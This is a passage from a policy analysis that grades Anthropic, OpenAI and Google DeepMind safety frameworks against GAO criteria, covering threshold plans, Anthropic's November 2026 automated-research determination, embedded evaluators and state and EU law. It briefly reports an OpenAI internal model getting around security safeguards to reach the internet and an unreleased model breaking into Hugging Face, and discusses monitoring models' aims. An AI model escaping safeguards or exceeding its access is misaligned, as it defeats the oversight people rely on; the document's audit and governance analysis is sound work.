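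Companies also need to practice making fast decisions. NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills, and Stelling and colleagues gave it the highest score for escalation procedures. OpenAI gave drills a lower priority in the current version of its framework, saying it would focus on continuously attacking and assessing its safeguards. That work can show whether a filter holds, but it doesn't test whether the right people would respond when called.

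Under the Green Book, organisations with too few staff to separate duties should find other controls instead. That exception might cover a start-up with a dozen employees, but a company that can show a confidential report to 200 people has enough staff to have one person check another's decision.

### The verdicts

All three policies partially address this characteristic. GAO's criteria give credit for clear roles whether or not they are wise, so Anthropic doesn't lose credit for giving one officer many duties, and OpenAI gets full credit for how it settles disputes even though its advisers can always be overruled. Google DeepMind narrowly avoids a rating of "not addressed" because it requires internal approval before a release and describes when it might involve outside experts and governments.

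| Policy | Organizational roles, responsibilities and coordination |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | **Partially addressed.** Named approvers, automatic reports to the board and trust, and detailed protection for staff who report breaches; no rule for a disagreement between the two approvers, no word on who appoints the officer, and unclear approval for releases between Risk Reports |
| OpenAI | **Partially addressed.** A clear final decision-maker, a standing advisory group and a board that can reverse decisions; no named author for the risk assessments and no list of what the board must see |
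| Google DeepMind | **Partially addressed.** Internal approval before release and possible roles for outsiders; no named officer, team or committee, no stated power to overrule a decision and no method for settling disputes |

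## Implementation detail and what happens when a threshold is reached

Officials who know a decision is theirs still need to know what to do. GAO's last characteristic covers the steps for carrying out a strategy, the more detailed plans beneath it, and how it fits with other strategies and laws. The White House's 2023 cybersecurity plan, for example, gave each initiative a responsible agency and a due date. An AI company's nearest equivalent is its plan for when a model reaches a capability threshold. An auditor would want that plan to specify what staff must do, how soon, and which steps they can skip.

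### The plans beneath the policies

Anthropic has the most complete set of supporting documents and rules that connect them over time. If a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy changes. Each new report must also cover missed roadmap goals and important changes to safeguards since the last report, so readers can check consecutive reports against each other.

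OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, but sets no timetable for the work behind them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers how the company detects, handles and externally reports safety incidents. But the older Preparedness Framework doesn't refer to it, so anyone who opens the main policy won't find the incident plan there.

Google DeepMind's staff write a response plan after a model reaches an alert threshold. This resembles the 5G strategy, which included a promise of a later implementation plan, but Google DeepMind at least identifies the event that makes the plan due.

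### Firm duties, intentions and discretion

Companies' promises bind them to different degrees. A firm duty contains something a reader can check, such as a date or a condition. A stated intention has no deadline or test. Discretionary wording, such as "may" or "as appropriate", lets a company do nothing without breaking its promise. The table sorts nine sample clauses by these three types.

| Company | Firm duty | Stated intention | Discretion |
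|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | "Work toward a practice" of seeking public outside reviews | "May" tell the public about a confirmed breach with a material safety risk |
| OpenAI | Hold back a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Review the list of tracked risks periodically | Seek outside experts' feedback "where appropriate" |
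| Google DeepMind | Review the framework at least once a year | Protect a model's weights to a recommended security level | "May engage relevant external actors, including governments" |

SaferAI's researchers marked companies down for discretionary wording, but firm wording doesn't guarantee much by itself. OpenAI commits to putting safeguards in place before release, but sets no test for "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that they work. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That slightly overstates the problem, because OpenAI's staff must still write down their case for the safeguards and an executive must accept it, though two executives could apply very different standards and both comply.

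Anthropic's policy often lets the company decide whether the condition for a commitment has been met. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed in public. The 30-day deadline is firm, but Anthropic can take as long as it likes to make the determination. An auditor would recommend a second deadline, for example 30 days from the start of internal use.

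### Anthropic's plans and its advice to the industry

Anthropic lists its own plans for each threshold beside its recommendations for all developers, and the gap between them widens as the danger increases. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it will continuously meet the industry standard for known chemical and biological weapons and for misaligned models. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to "lead the industry".

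| Subject | What Anthropic plans at the automated-research threshold | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | Complete ambitious security research projects | Security roughly at RAND's Level 4, and a strong argument that even users backed by leading states won't become much more dangerous |
| People inside the company | Central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats | Controls that even the chief executive would struggle to get around |
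| The models' own aims | Systematic alignment assessments | A strong argument that models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, allowing for evidence that models may have manipulated |
| Jailbreaks | Internal testers who outperform the participants in its bug bounties | Safeguards that well-funded, well-staffed groups are unlikely to get past reliably |

Anthropic could complete every item in the middle column and still be unable to make the arguments in the right column, because most of the plans are activities and most of the recommendations are results.

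Williams and Freund think it was sensible to separate the two, since a company shouldn't promise what it won't do alone. But they think Anthropic could have promised more for itself with little sacrifice. For example, it could have promised minimum staffing for its roadmap goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability, neither of which would require cooperation from competitors.

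### When competitors' conduct changes the rules

All three companies let competitors' conduct affect their own safeguards, but in quite different ways. In the table, "highly capable" is Anthropic's term for a model that crosses its automated-research threshold.

| Company | What must be true of competitors | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model, while Anthropic has one or is about to | It must require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
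| Anthropic | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | It must match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed |
| Anthropic | Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | It must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
| OpenAI | One has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards in that area, under conditions |
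| Google DeepMind | Similar models are already available | Reviewers may count this in favour of a release |

When OpenAI adopted its rule, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. As conditions, the framework requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

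The condition about overall risk matters most. Suppose a rival's filters stop 60 of every 100 dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 99. OpenAI could let its figure fall to 70 and still be more protective than the rival, though 30 times as many dangerous requests would get through as before. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would prevent this.

OpenAI starts from a high standard and may lower it if a rival is careless. Anthropic, as Williams and Freund explain, now starts from a lower standard and raises it when rivals are careful or far behind. One careless company therefore can't lower Anthropic's standard, but it can keep the higher standard from taking effect. For example, if four of five competitors could show that their highly capable models were safe and the fifth could not, Anthropic would have no duty to delay until it matched the four.

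Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. In the most likely situation, a close race between companies with uneven safeguards, the first two rows of the table don't apply, and Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

These clauses all depend on marginal risk. Considering it is reasonable, because withholding a model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the same reasoning can justify each release in a series whose combined effect nobody would accept. Suppose three companies release equally dangerous models, and each model's safeguards have a 90% chance of stopping a determined group. If the safeguards fail independently, the group's chance of getting past at least one set is 10% with one model, 19% with two and about 27% with three. The third company can truthfully say it added less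 risk than the first, even though the total has nearly tripled.

Anthropic has the best disclosure rules for this problem. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies going ahead partly by its own low marginal risk, it must also compare competitors' models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Google DeepMind has nothing comparable to these rules or to OpenAI's conditions.

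### How Anthropic defines automated research

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, so its policy can be judged on a real case. There are two ways to meet the threshold. One is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The other is the doubled pace of progress described earlier, which Anthropic must "observe or expect". It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

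In July, Anthropic said that AI would not meet the threshold by keeping progress at its old pace when it would otherwise have fallen to half that. AI would be doubling the pace in that case, but Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace isn't evidence of that.

The words "or expect" matter because benchmark scores come after the research that produced the model, so a company that waited for them would act late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic acknowledges this in its stock market filings. On October 26, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

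### METR's estimate and the August Risk Report

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved about 15 interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and that the team took no payment from Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

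The main evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic compares its progress with what it would expect without AI, so an estimate of "twice as fast" doesn't settle whether the company had met its threshold. As a rough illustration, suppose the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2. If AI caused 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1.2, and the new pace is only about 1.7 times that. If AI caused all of the increase, the new pace is exactly double what it would have been without AI. The answer therefore depends on AI's share of the increase, which METR called substantially uncertain.

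METR also disagreed with how Anthropic had described its progress in August. Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI in the public Risk Report but put it below a factor of 2. It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

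The public statement was literally true but misleading. The uncertainty was too large to meaningfully distinguish 1.97 from 2, yet a reader could easily have imagined a comfortable margin. Giving a range would have prevented the misunderstanding.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15, the date the report covered, were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. In May, METR (2026) had been more critical of the February Risk Report, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR thought the sample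 and the wording of the questions made the results weak evidence.

Anthropic's policy defines the doubling in detail but doesn't specify how confident the company must be that it has happened. If Anthropic must be fairly sure, it could reasonably have said in August that the threshold hadn't been reached, but if a serious possibility is enough, it should have said that it had. OpenAI sometimes treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule this out, and the same practice would have settled the question for Anthropic.

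### The determination of November 10

Anthropic's position changed within eight days. On November 2, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the model's technical report) that the model did not seem to meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The next day, Anthropic filed another amendment, announcing that it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

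Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research effort. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, which supports Anthropic's expectation. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

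Outsiders can't check the forecast, however. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which is a real danger here. But it could still have published a range for the acceleration it expected, since METR had just published one for the acceleration so far.

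Readers learned from a document for investors that Anthropic had met a threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss thresholds in its Risk Reports, but not to announce promptly that it has met one. Anthropic published its previous report in August, so it could have waited until February to tell the public.

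### What the policy then required

Anthropic's policy required the company to carry out the plans listed for the threshold. The company had already finished some, such as internal red-teaming, but monitoring of internal AI development was not due until January 1.

Anthropic had therefore met the threshold before it finished building a safeguard meant for that threshold. The policy sets no deadline for completing the plans once the company meets the threshold, so this isn't a breach. It also doesn't require Anthropic to slow its research in the meantime, even though the monitoring is meant to catch problems in that research.

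It is also unclear whether the determination triggered the policy's other duties. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, and its duties to delay also depend on whether a model is highly capable. A model qualifies if the company concludes that "it" crosses the automated-research threshold. But Anthropic based its determination on a trend and on future models. It had just reported that its newest released model didn't seem to meet the threshold. Someone could therefore argue that no highly capable model existed yet, so no outside review was due. The duties to delay might apply sooner, because they also cover models that the company will "imminently" develop.

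Even if they did, the conditions about competitors probably weren't met. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for the industry to slow down and describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. That makes it hard to find "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic would also have needed strong evidence about the safeguards of every competitor at that level. So its policy probably did not require it to delay anything.

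### What Anthropic did on its own initiative

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the explanation that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

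Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. This pause affects what customers get and is separate from the pretraining delay, which affects what the company builds.

Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier". During that time, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Of all the measures, this addresses the automated-research threshold most directly, because it interrupts the loop in which one model helps to build the next. Amodei wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause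 on the release of its next AI model*), which is roughly four to six times as long as the trial.

Nolan also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The extra staff came from capabilities work, whereas in May one security project had displaced another.

These measures go well beyond the plans in the policy, and Anthropic deserves credit for taking them, but they don't count toward a grade of the policy because none of them is in the text that was in force. Without a written standard, outsiders can't tell in January whether the company met its "higher standard" or lowered it, or how much it gave up by delaying. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one generation of models and moved its computing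 power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway, which outsiders could have checked against a published schedule.

### Would detailed plans have been wrong by November?

Anthropic argues that lists of required controls for future models are "overly rigid", and it has good evidence from its own history. It once treated a model's early ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then concluded that models at that level didn't need them. It also used to require comprehensive tests every three months, and found that testing so often lowered the quality of the tests. If Anthropic had written a detailed list in 2023 of controls for automated research, some of it would probably have been useless by 2026.

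But Anthropic could have decided years earlier how soon to announce that it had met a threshold, whether training may continue while safeguards are unfinished, and who decides when a delay ends. These details, which were missing in November, didn't depend on predicting technology.

Amodei's own proposal for legislation weakens the argument further, because its waiting period for powerful models is a detailed rule written before anyone knows what those models will be like. Laws are usually much harder to change than company policies, and Anthropic revised its policy five times in 2026, so if such a rule makes sense in a law, a version of it makes sense in the policy too.

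Anthropic could reply that a law would also bind its competitors, whereas it could lose the lead if it alone promised to wait 60 days. This is the best argument for keeping a company's own waiting period short, but it doesn't justify having none, because Anthropic has now accepted both a 14-day wait and a six-week delay without any agreement from its rivals. It may have felt able to do so only because it was in a strong position, and a fixed promise would still apply if that position weakened.

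A default rule that the company could change would deal with most of this. For example, a company could promise to announce within seven days that it has met a threshold, publish its reasons within 30 days, and not start a larger training run until it has finished the safeguards planned for that threshold. To keep the company flexible, the board could vote to change any of these terms, but it would have to publish each change and the reason for it.

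The personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published with Anthropic's February rewrite, says some readers will probably be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but notes that the company could always revise its policy. That is true, and being able to revise default rules makes them less frightening to adopt. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to ignore or rewrite a threshold if crossing it looks harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no model has technically crossed one. He would still like them to honour thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, which matters because a threshold adds little to executives' judgement if it applies only when they already agree with it.

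Such rules are already needed. Lotz reports that in September OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

### The verdicts

All three policies partially address this characteristic. Anthropic has the best links between documents, and OpenAI has the clearest rule about what must happen before a release.

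| Policy | Integration and implementation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | **Partially addressed.** Supporting documents that refer to one another, a list of plans for each threshold and stated conditions about competitors; no deadlines after it meets a threshold, no rule on whether training may continue, and unclear duties when it meets the threshold by expectation |
| OpenAI | **Partially addressed.** Safeguards before release at the High level and during development at the Critical level, with stated conditions for lowering them; no test for "sufficiently minimize" and no timetable. The Frontier Governance Framework, which doesn't affect the verdict, adds procedures for incidents |
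| Google DeepMind | **Partially addressed.** Alert thresholds that lead to a response plan, and a safety case before release; recommended rather than required security, safeguards left to later plans, and no conditions on arguments about marginal risk |

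## Outside inspection and what the law requires

When Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, outsiders had to take much of the evidence on trust. If a federal agency makes a similar claim, GAO can demand the records behind it. AI companies have begun to let outsiders look at their records, but mostly on terms the companies negotiate.

### How GAO inspects an agency

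GAO usually begins an audit because Congress asked for it. Staff request documents and data from the agency and interview its officials. If the agency withholds records, the Comptroller General can demand them in writing, report the refusal to Congress and eventually sue. Lawsuits are rare, but officials know GAO can sue.

Auditors look for evidence to support what officials tell them. They give more weight to the minutes of a meeting than to someone's memory of it. For each finding, they set out the criterion, the actual situation, why the two differ and what harm the difference could do.

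GAO then sends the agency a draft and generally gives it up to 30 days to comment. The White House cyber office used this stage to get one finding withdrawn. An agency can't veto the report, but GAO publishes the agency's written comments so readers can compare the two sides.

GAO addresses each recommendation to a particular official. Within 180 days, the head of the agency must tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about it. GAO checks every open recommendation at least once a year and posts its status online. NASA Watch, a news site about the space agency, quotes a 2026 letter in which GAO told NASA's administrator that 46 recommendations were still open in July. Four of those were priorities, and NASA had not implemented any priority recommendation since the previous August.

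According to the same letter, GAO reported in January 2026 that agencies across the government had implemented 77% of the recommendations it made five years earlier. NASA's rate was 72%. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* also gives a figure of 77% for its work on duplicated programs, but that includes 5% that Congress and agencies had only partially addressed.

GAO can't order agencies to act, so the 77% implementation rate suggests that publicity, compulsory replies and repeated checks have some effect. But the rate counts every recommendation equally, so an agency can raise it by doing the easy ones first. GAO also decides when a recommendation is finished. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal year 2026 puts the financial benefits of its work that year at $62.5 billion.

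### Anthropic's outside reviews

Anthropic has the most detailed rules of the three companies on outside review. It must get a full review of a Risk Report if the model crosses the automated-research threshold and the report is heavily redacted, meaning the public version leaves out too much for a reader to meaningfully judge the conclusions. Otherwise, it only aims to get a review, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. A review requested by the Trust may be private.

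This rule doesn't require a review when Anthropic heavily redacts a report on a less capable model, even though readers are just as unable to check it. Anthropic's list of plans for the automated-research threshold does include an outside review, with no condition about redactions. But that list is only an overview, so the narrower rule probably applies.

Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting its board, and the trust must approve them. They need experience with tests for dangerous abilities, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company also wants reviewers whose income and reputation don't depend entirely on firms like itself. These safeguards are sensible, but a federal agency has no say in who audits it.

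The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, with only the redactions the law requires or Anthropic needs to protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess the reasoning, list disagreements, recommend ways to reduce risk and judge whether the public redactions are fair. They can't reveal confidential information, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

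The review starts after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report, so it may come too late to affect their decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. Anthropic doesn't promise to answer the reviewers' recommendations, so it could ignore a proposal for stronger filters without breaking its policy, whereas a federal agency would have to explain to Congress why it did so.

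METR had already tried this kind of review. In a pilot, METR (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key Anthropic employees. METR (2026) later read the unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's arguments and redactions.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm, for instance, that Risk Reports came out on time and reached the board. The check doesn't cover "substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass it with a report that was on time but badly reasoned. The policy doesn't require the company to publish the result.

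### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, the heads of several AI companies called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and see much of what its employees see. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had started work with employee-like access by October 15. Anthropic was also using SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of these arrangements.

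| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, with no stated end date | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
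| Limits on publication | Redactions in categories fixed in advance | Redactions of confidential information, and a special rule for what employees say | Redactions of non-public information, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Anthropic gives the METR team laptops and desks and encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions of material such as customer data and model architectures. METR may tell the public whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

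METR worked under broader restrictions when it studied how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. If the new categories are as narrow as Anthropic says, METR's next reports should contain more of the evidence.

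Anthropic compares METR's embedded team to the examiners whom regulators station at large banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and no law requires it to keep the team. Anthropic's safety policy doesn't mention embedded evaluators either, so the company could end the arrangement without changing the policy.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to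 more people.

The critics are right that OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he is glad the program exists and thinks the partners are credible.

The strangest of OpenAI's terms covers what its employees say. Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Requiring a second source is reasonable, since GAO also wants support for what officials say, but GAO doesn't ask the agency for permission to use their statements. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right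 to explain such limits as essential.

Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, which is a serious restriction given that an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. The full findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, much as GAO can give Congress a classified version of a report. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, and will publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

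These terms are still better than OpenAI's earlier ones. Under the contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers needed written approval before publishing, and anything they learned from an unreleased model was confidential. OpenAI did set one good precedent in that period, by doing what GAO would expect of any agency. When outsiders reviewed its methods for testing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

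OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes none of these arrangements. It provides for outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available.

Google DeepMind's framework also leaves outside involvement to the company's discretion. The company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was among the leaders who called in September for embedded evaluators, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The framework's next revision would be an obvious place to commit to them.

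In a letter with more than 100 signatories, the forum asks companies to use evaluators who control their own reports, do no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot. Goodfire's independence is less clear because its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

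GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A six-week pilot is much more limited, but it may still be a sensible start, because Transluce and OpenAI have to learn how to share sensitive records safely. They intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027.

### How much confidence an inspection justifies

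An outsider who tested one model for a week and another who read a year of internal records can both claim to have assessed a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such assessments.

- Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. It matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
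- Level 2 gives the auditor more non-public information and less reason to rely on the company's statements, and covers risks across the whole company. It is the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Level 3 takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted. It isn't yet feasible.
- Level 4 involves continuous checks that can rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

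Suppose a company claims that its weapons filters check every conversation. At the first level, an auditor might attack the public product and find that the filters work. At the second, the auditor might also look at how staff and contractors use the models, and discover a setting that turns the filters off. Anthropic had this problem with its contractors, which a test of the public product wouldn't have found. At the fourth level, the auditor would also have to establish that nobody had forged the logs.

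By this standard, METR's work at Anthropic looks closer to Level 2 than Transluce's pilot does, because METR can see more of the company and its staff can talk freely with employees. But the levels measure the strength of the audit, so a company could still pass a Level 2 audit against a weak standard. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, since a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days.

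The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could all gain work from more auditing. That is a reason to examine the case for more auditing carefully, but these contributors are also among the few people who have tried to do such audits.

The next table sets GAO's procedure beside the best equivalent at any of the three companies.

| Step | GAO and a federal agency | Best equivalent at an AI company |
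|---|---|---|
| Access | A legal right to records | METR's employee-like access at Anthropic, by agreement |
| Evidence | Documents, data and interviews | Much the same for METR; selected material for OpenAI's assessors |
| Comment on the draft | The agency can object but can't veto | Companies can require or request redactions, which evaluators can disclose |
| Public recommendations | Normal practice | Part of Anthropic's formal outside reviews |
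| Required reply | In writing to Congress within 180 days | None |
| Follow-up | At least yearly | None required |

The companies have made the most progress on access, which looked like the hardest step a year ago. Replying to recommendations would be far easier. In its next Risk Report, for example, Anthropic could list every outside recommendation and what it has done about each one.

### What the laws require

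Three American states and the European Union now regulate these policies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using very large amounts of computing power. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar.

In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the EU's code of practice sets out how they can show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The table compares California's law and the code with GAO's six characteristics.

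| Characteristic | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | A legal definition of catastrophic risk, and published reasons for any material change to the policy | Four risks that every signatory must cover: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Problem and risk | Thresholds, and an account of how the company assesses risks, including from internal use | Estimates of how likely and how severe each harm is |
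| Goals and measures | A yearly review of the policy | Criteria for acceptable risk, and a forecast of when models will reach the next risk tier |
| Resources | Nothing | "Appropriate" staff, money and computing power |
| Roles | An account of internal governance, and a channel for staff to report dangers | Defined responsibilities for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking risks |
| Implementation | A duty to follow the published policy, and plans for responding to incidents | A report on each model, deadlines for reporting incidents and, with some exceptions, outside evaluation |

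The code comes closer to GAO's list. It would fill several gaps in the graded policies, including the missing cyber threshold in Anthropic's, the missing loss-of-control threshold in OpenAI's and the unnamed decision-makers in Google DeepMind's. But companies send their full documents only to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish just summaries, and only when these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. A regulator may therefore know how likely a company thinks a catastrophe is without the public knowing.

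California requires developers to publish their safety policies but otherwise requires less of them. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors but isn't required to use any. If it redacts its policy, it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full text for five years. It must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours.

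Because a company must follow its published policy, each specific promise it makes adds legal risk. A company that promises to test every model for 200 hours and stops at 190 has broken the law, but one that promises "appropriate" testing and stops at the same point probably hasn't. Anthropic has partly avoided this problem by meeting legal requirements in separate documents, which leaves it freer to be ambitious in its main policy but makes it less clear that California could enforce the promises there. The state does forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and that rule still applies to the main policy.

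A legal minimum would reduce this incentive to be vague. For example, a law could require every large developer to publish how many people test its models, so that no company would take on extra risk by being the only one to publish.

### Penalties and enforcement in December 2026

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic spends that much on computing about every 13 minutes, by Josh You's estimate. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Publicity and the cost of an investigation probably worry large companies more than these fines do.

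The European Commission can impose much larger fines, up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion in turnover could therefore be fined $1.5 billion. The Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November that New York had opened registration for large developers. Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of these companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, but the audits don't begin until 2028. Their value will depend on who chooses the auditor and whether the auditor can criticise a weak policy or only check that the company followed it.

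None of these laws requires a company to publish what its safety work costs, set dated goals for improving its safeguards, report against a numerical target for how well those safeguards work, or have a rule for settling disputes between safety and product teams. The companies' policies are weakest on the first three, so complying with the law won't by itself raise their grades much.

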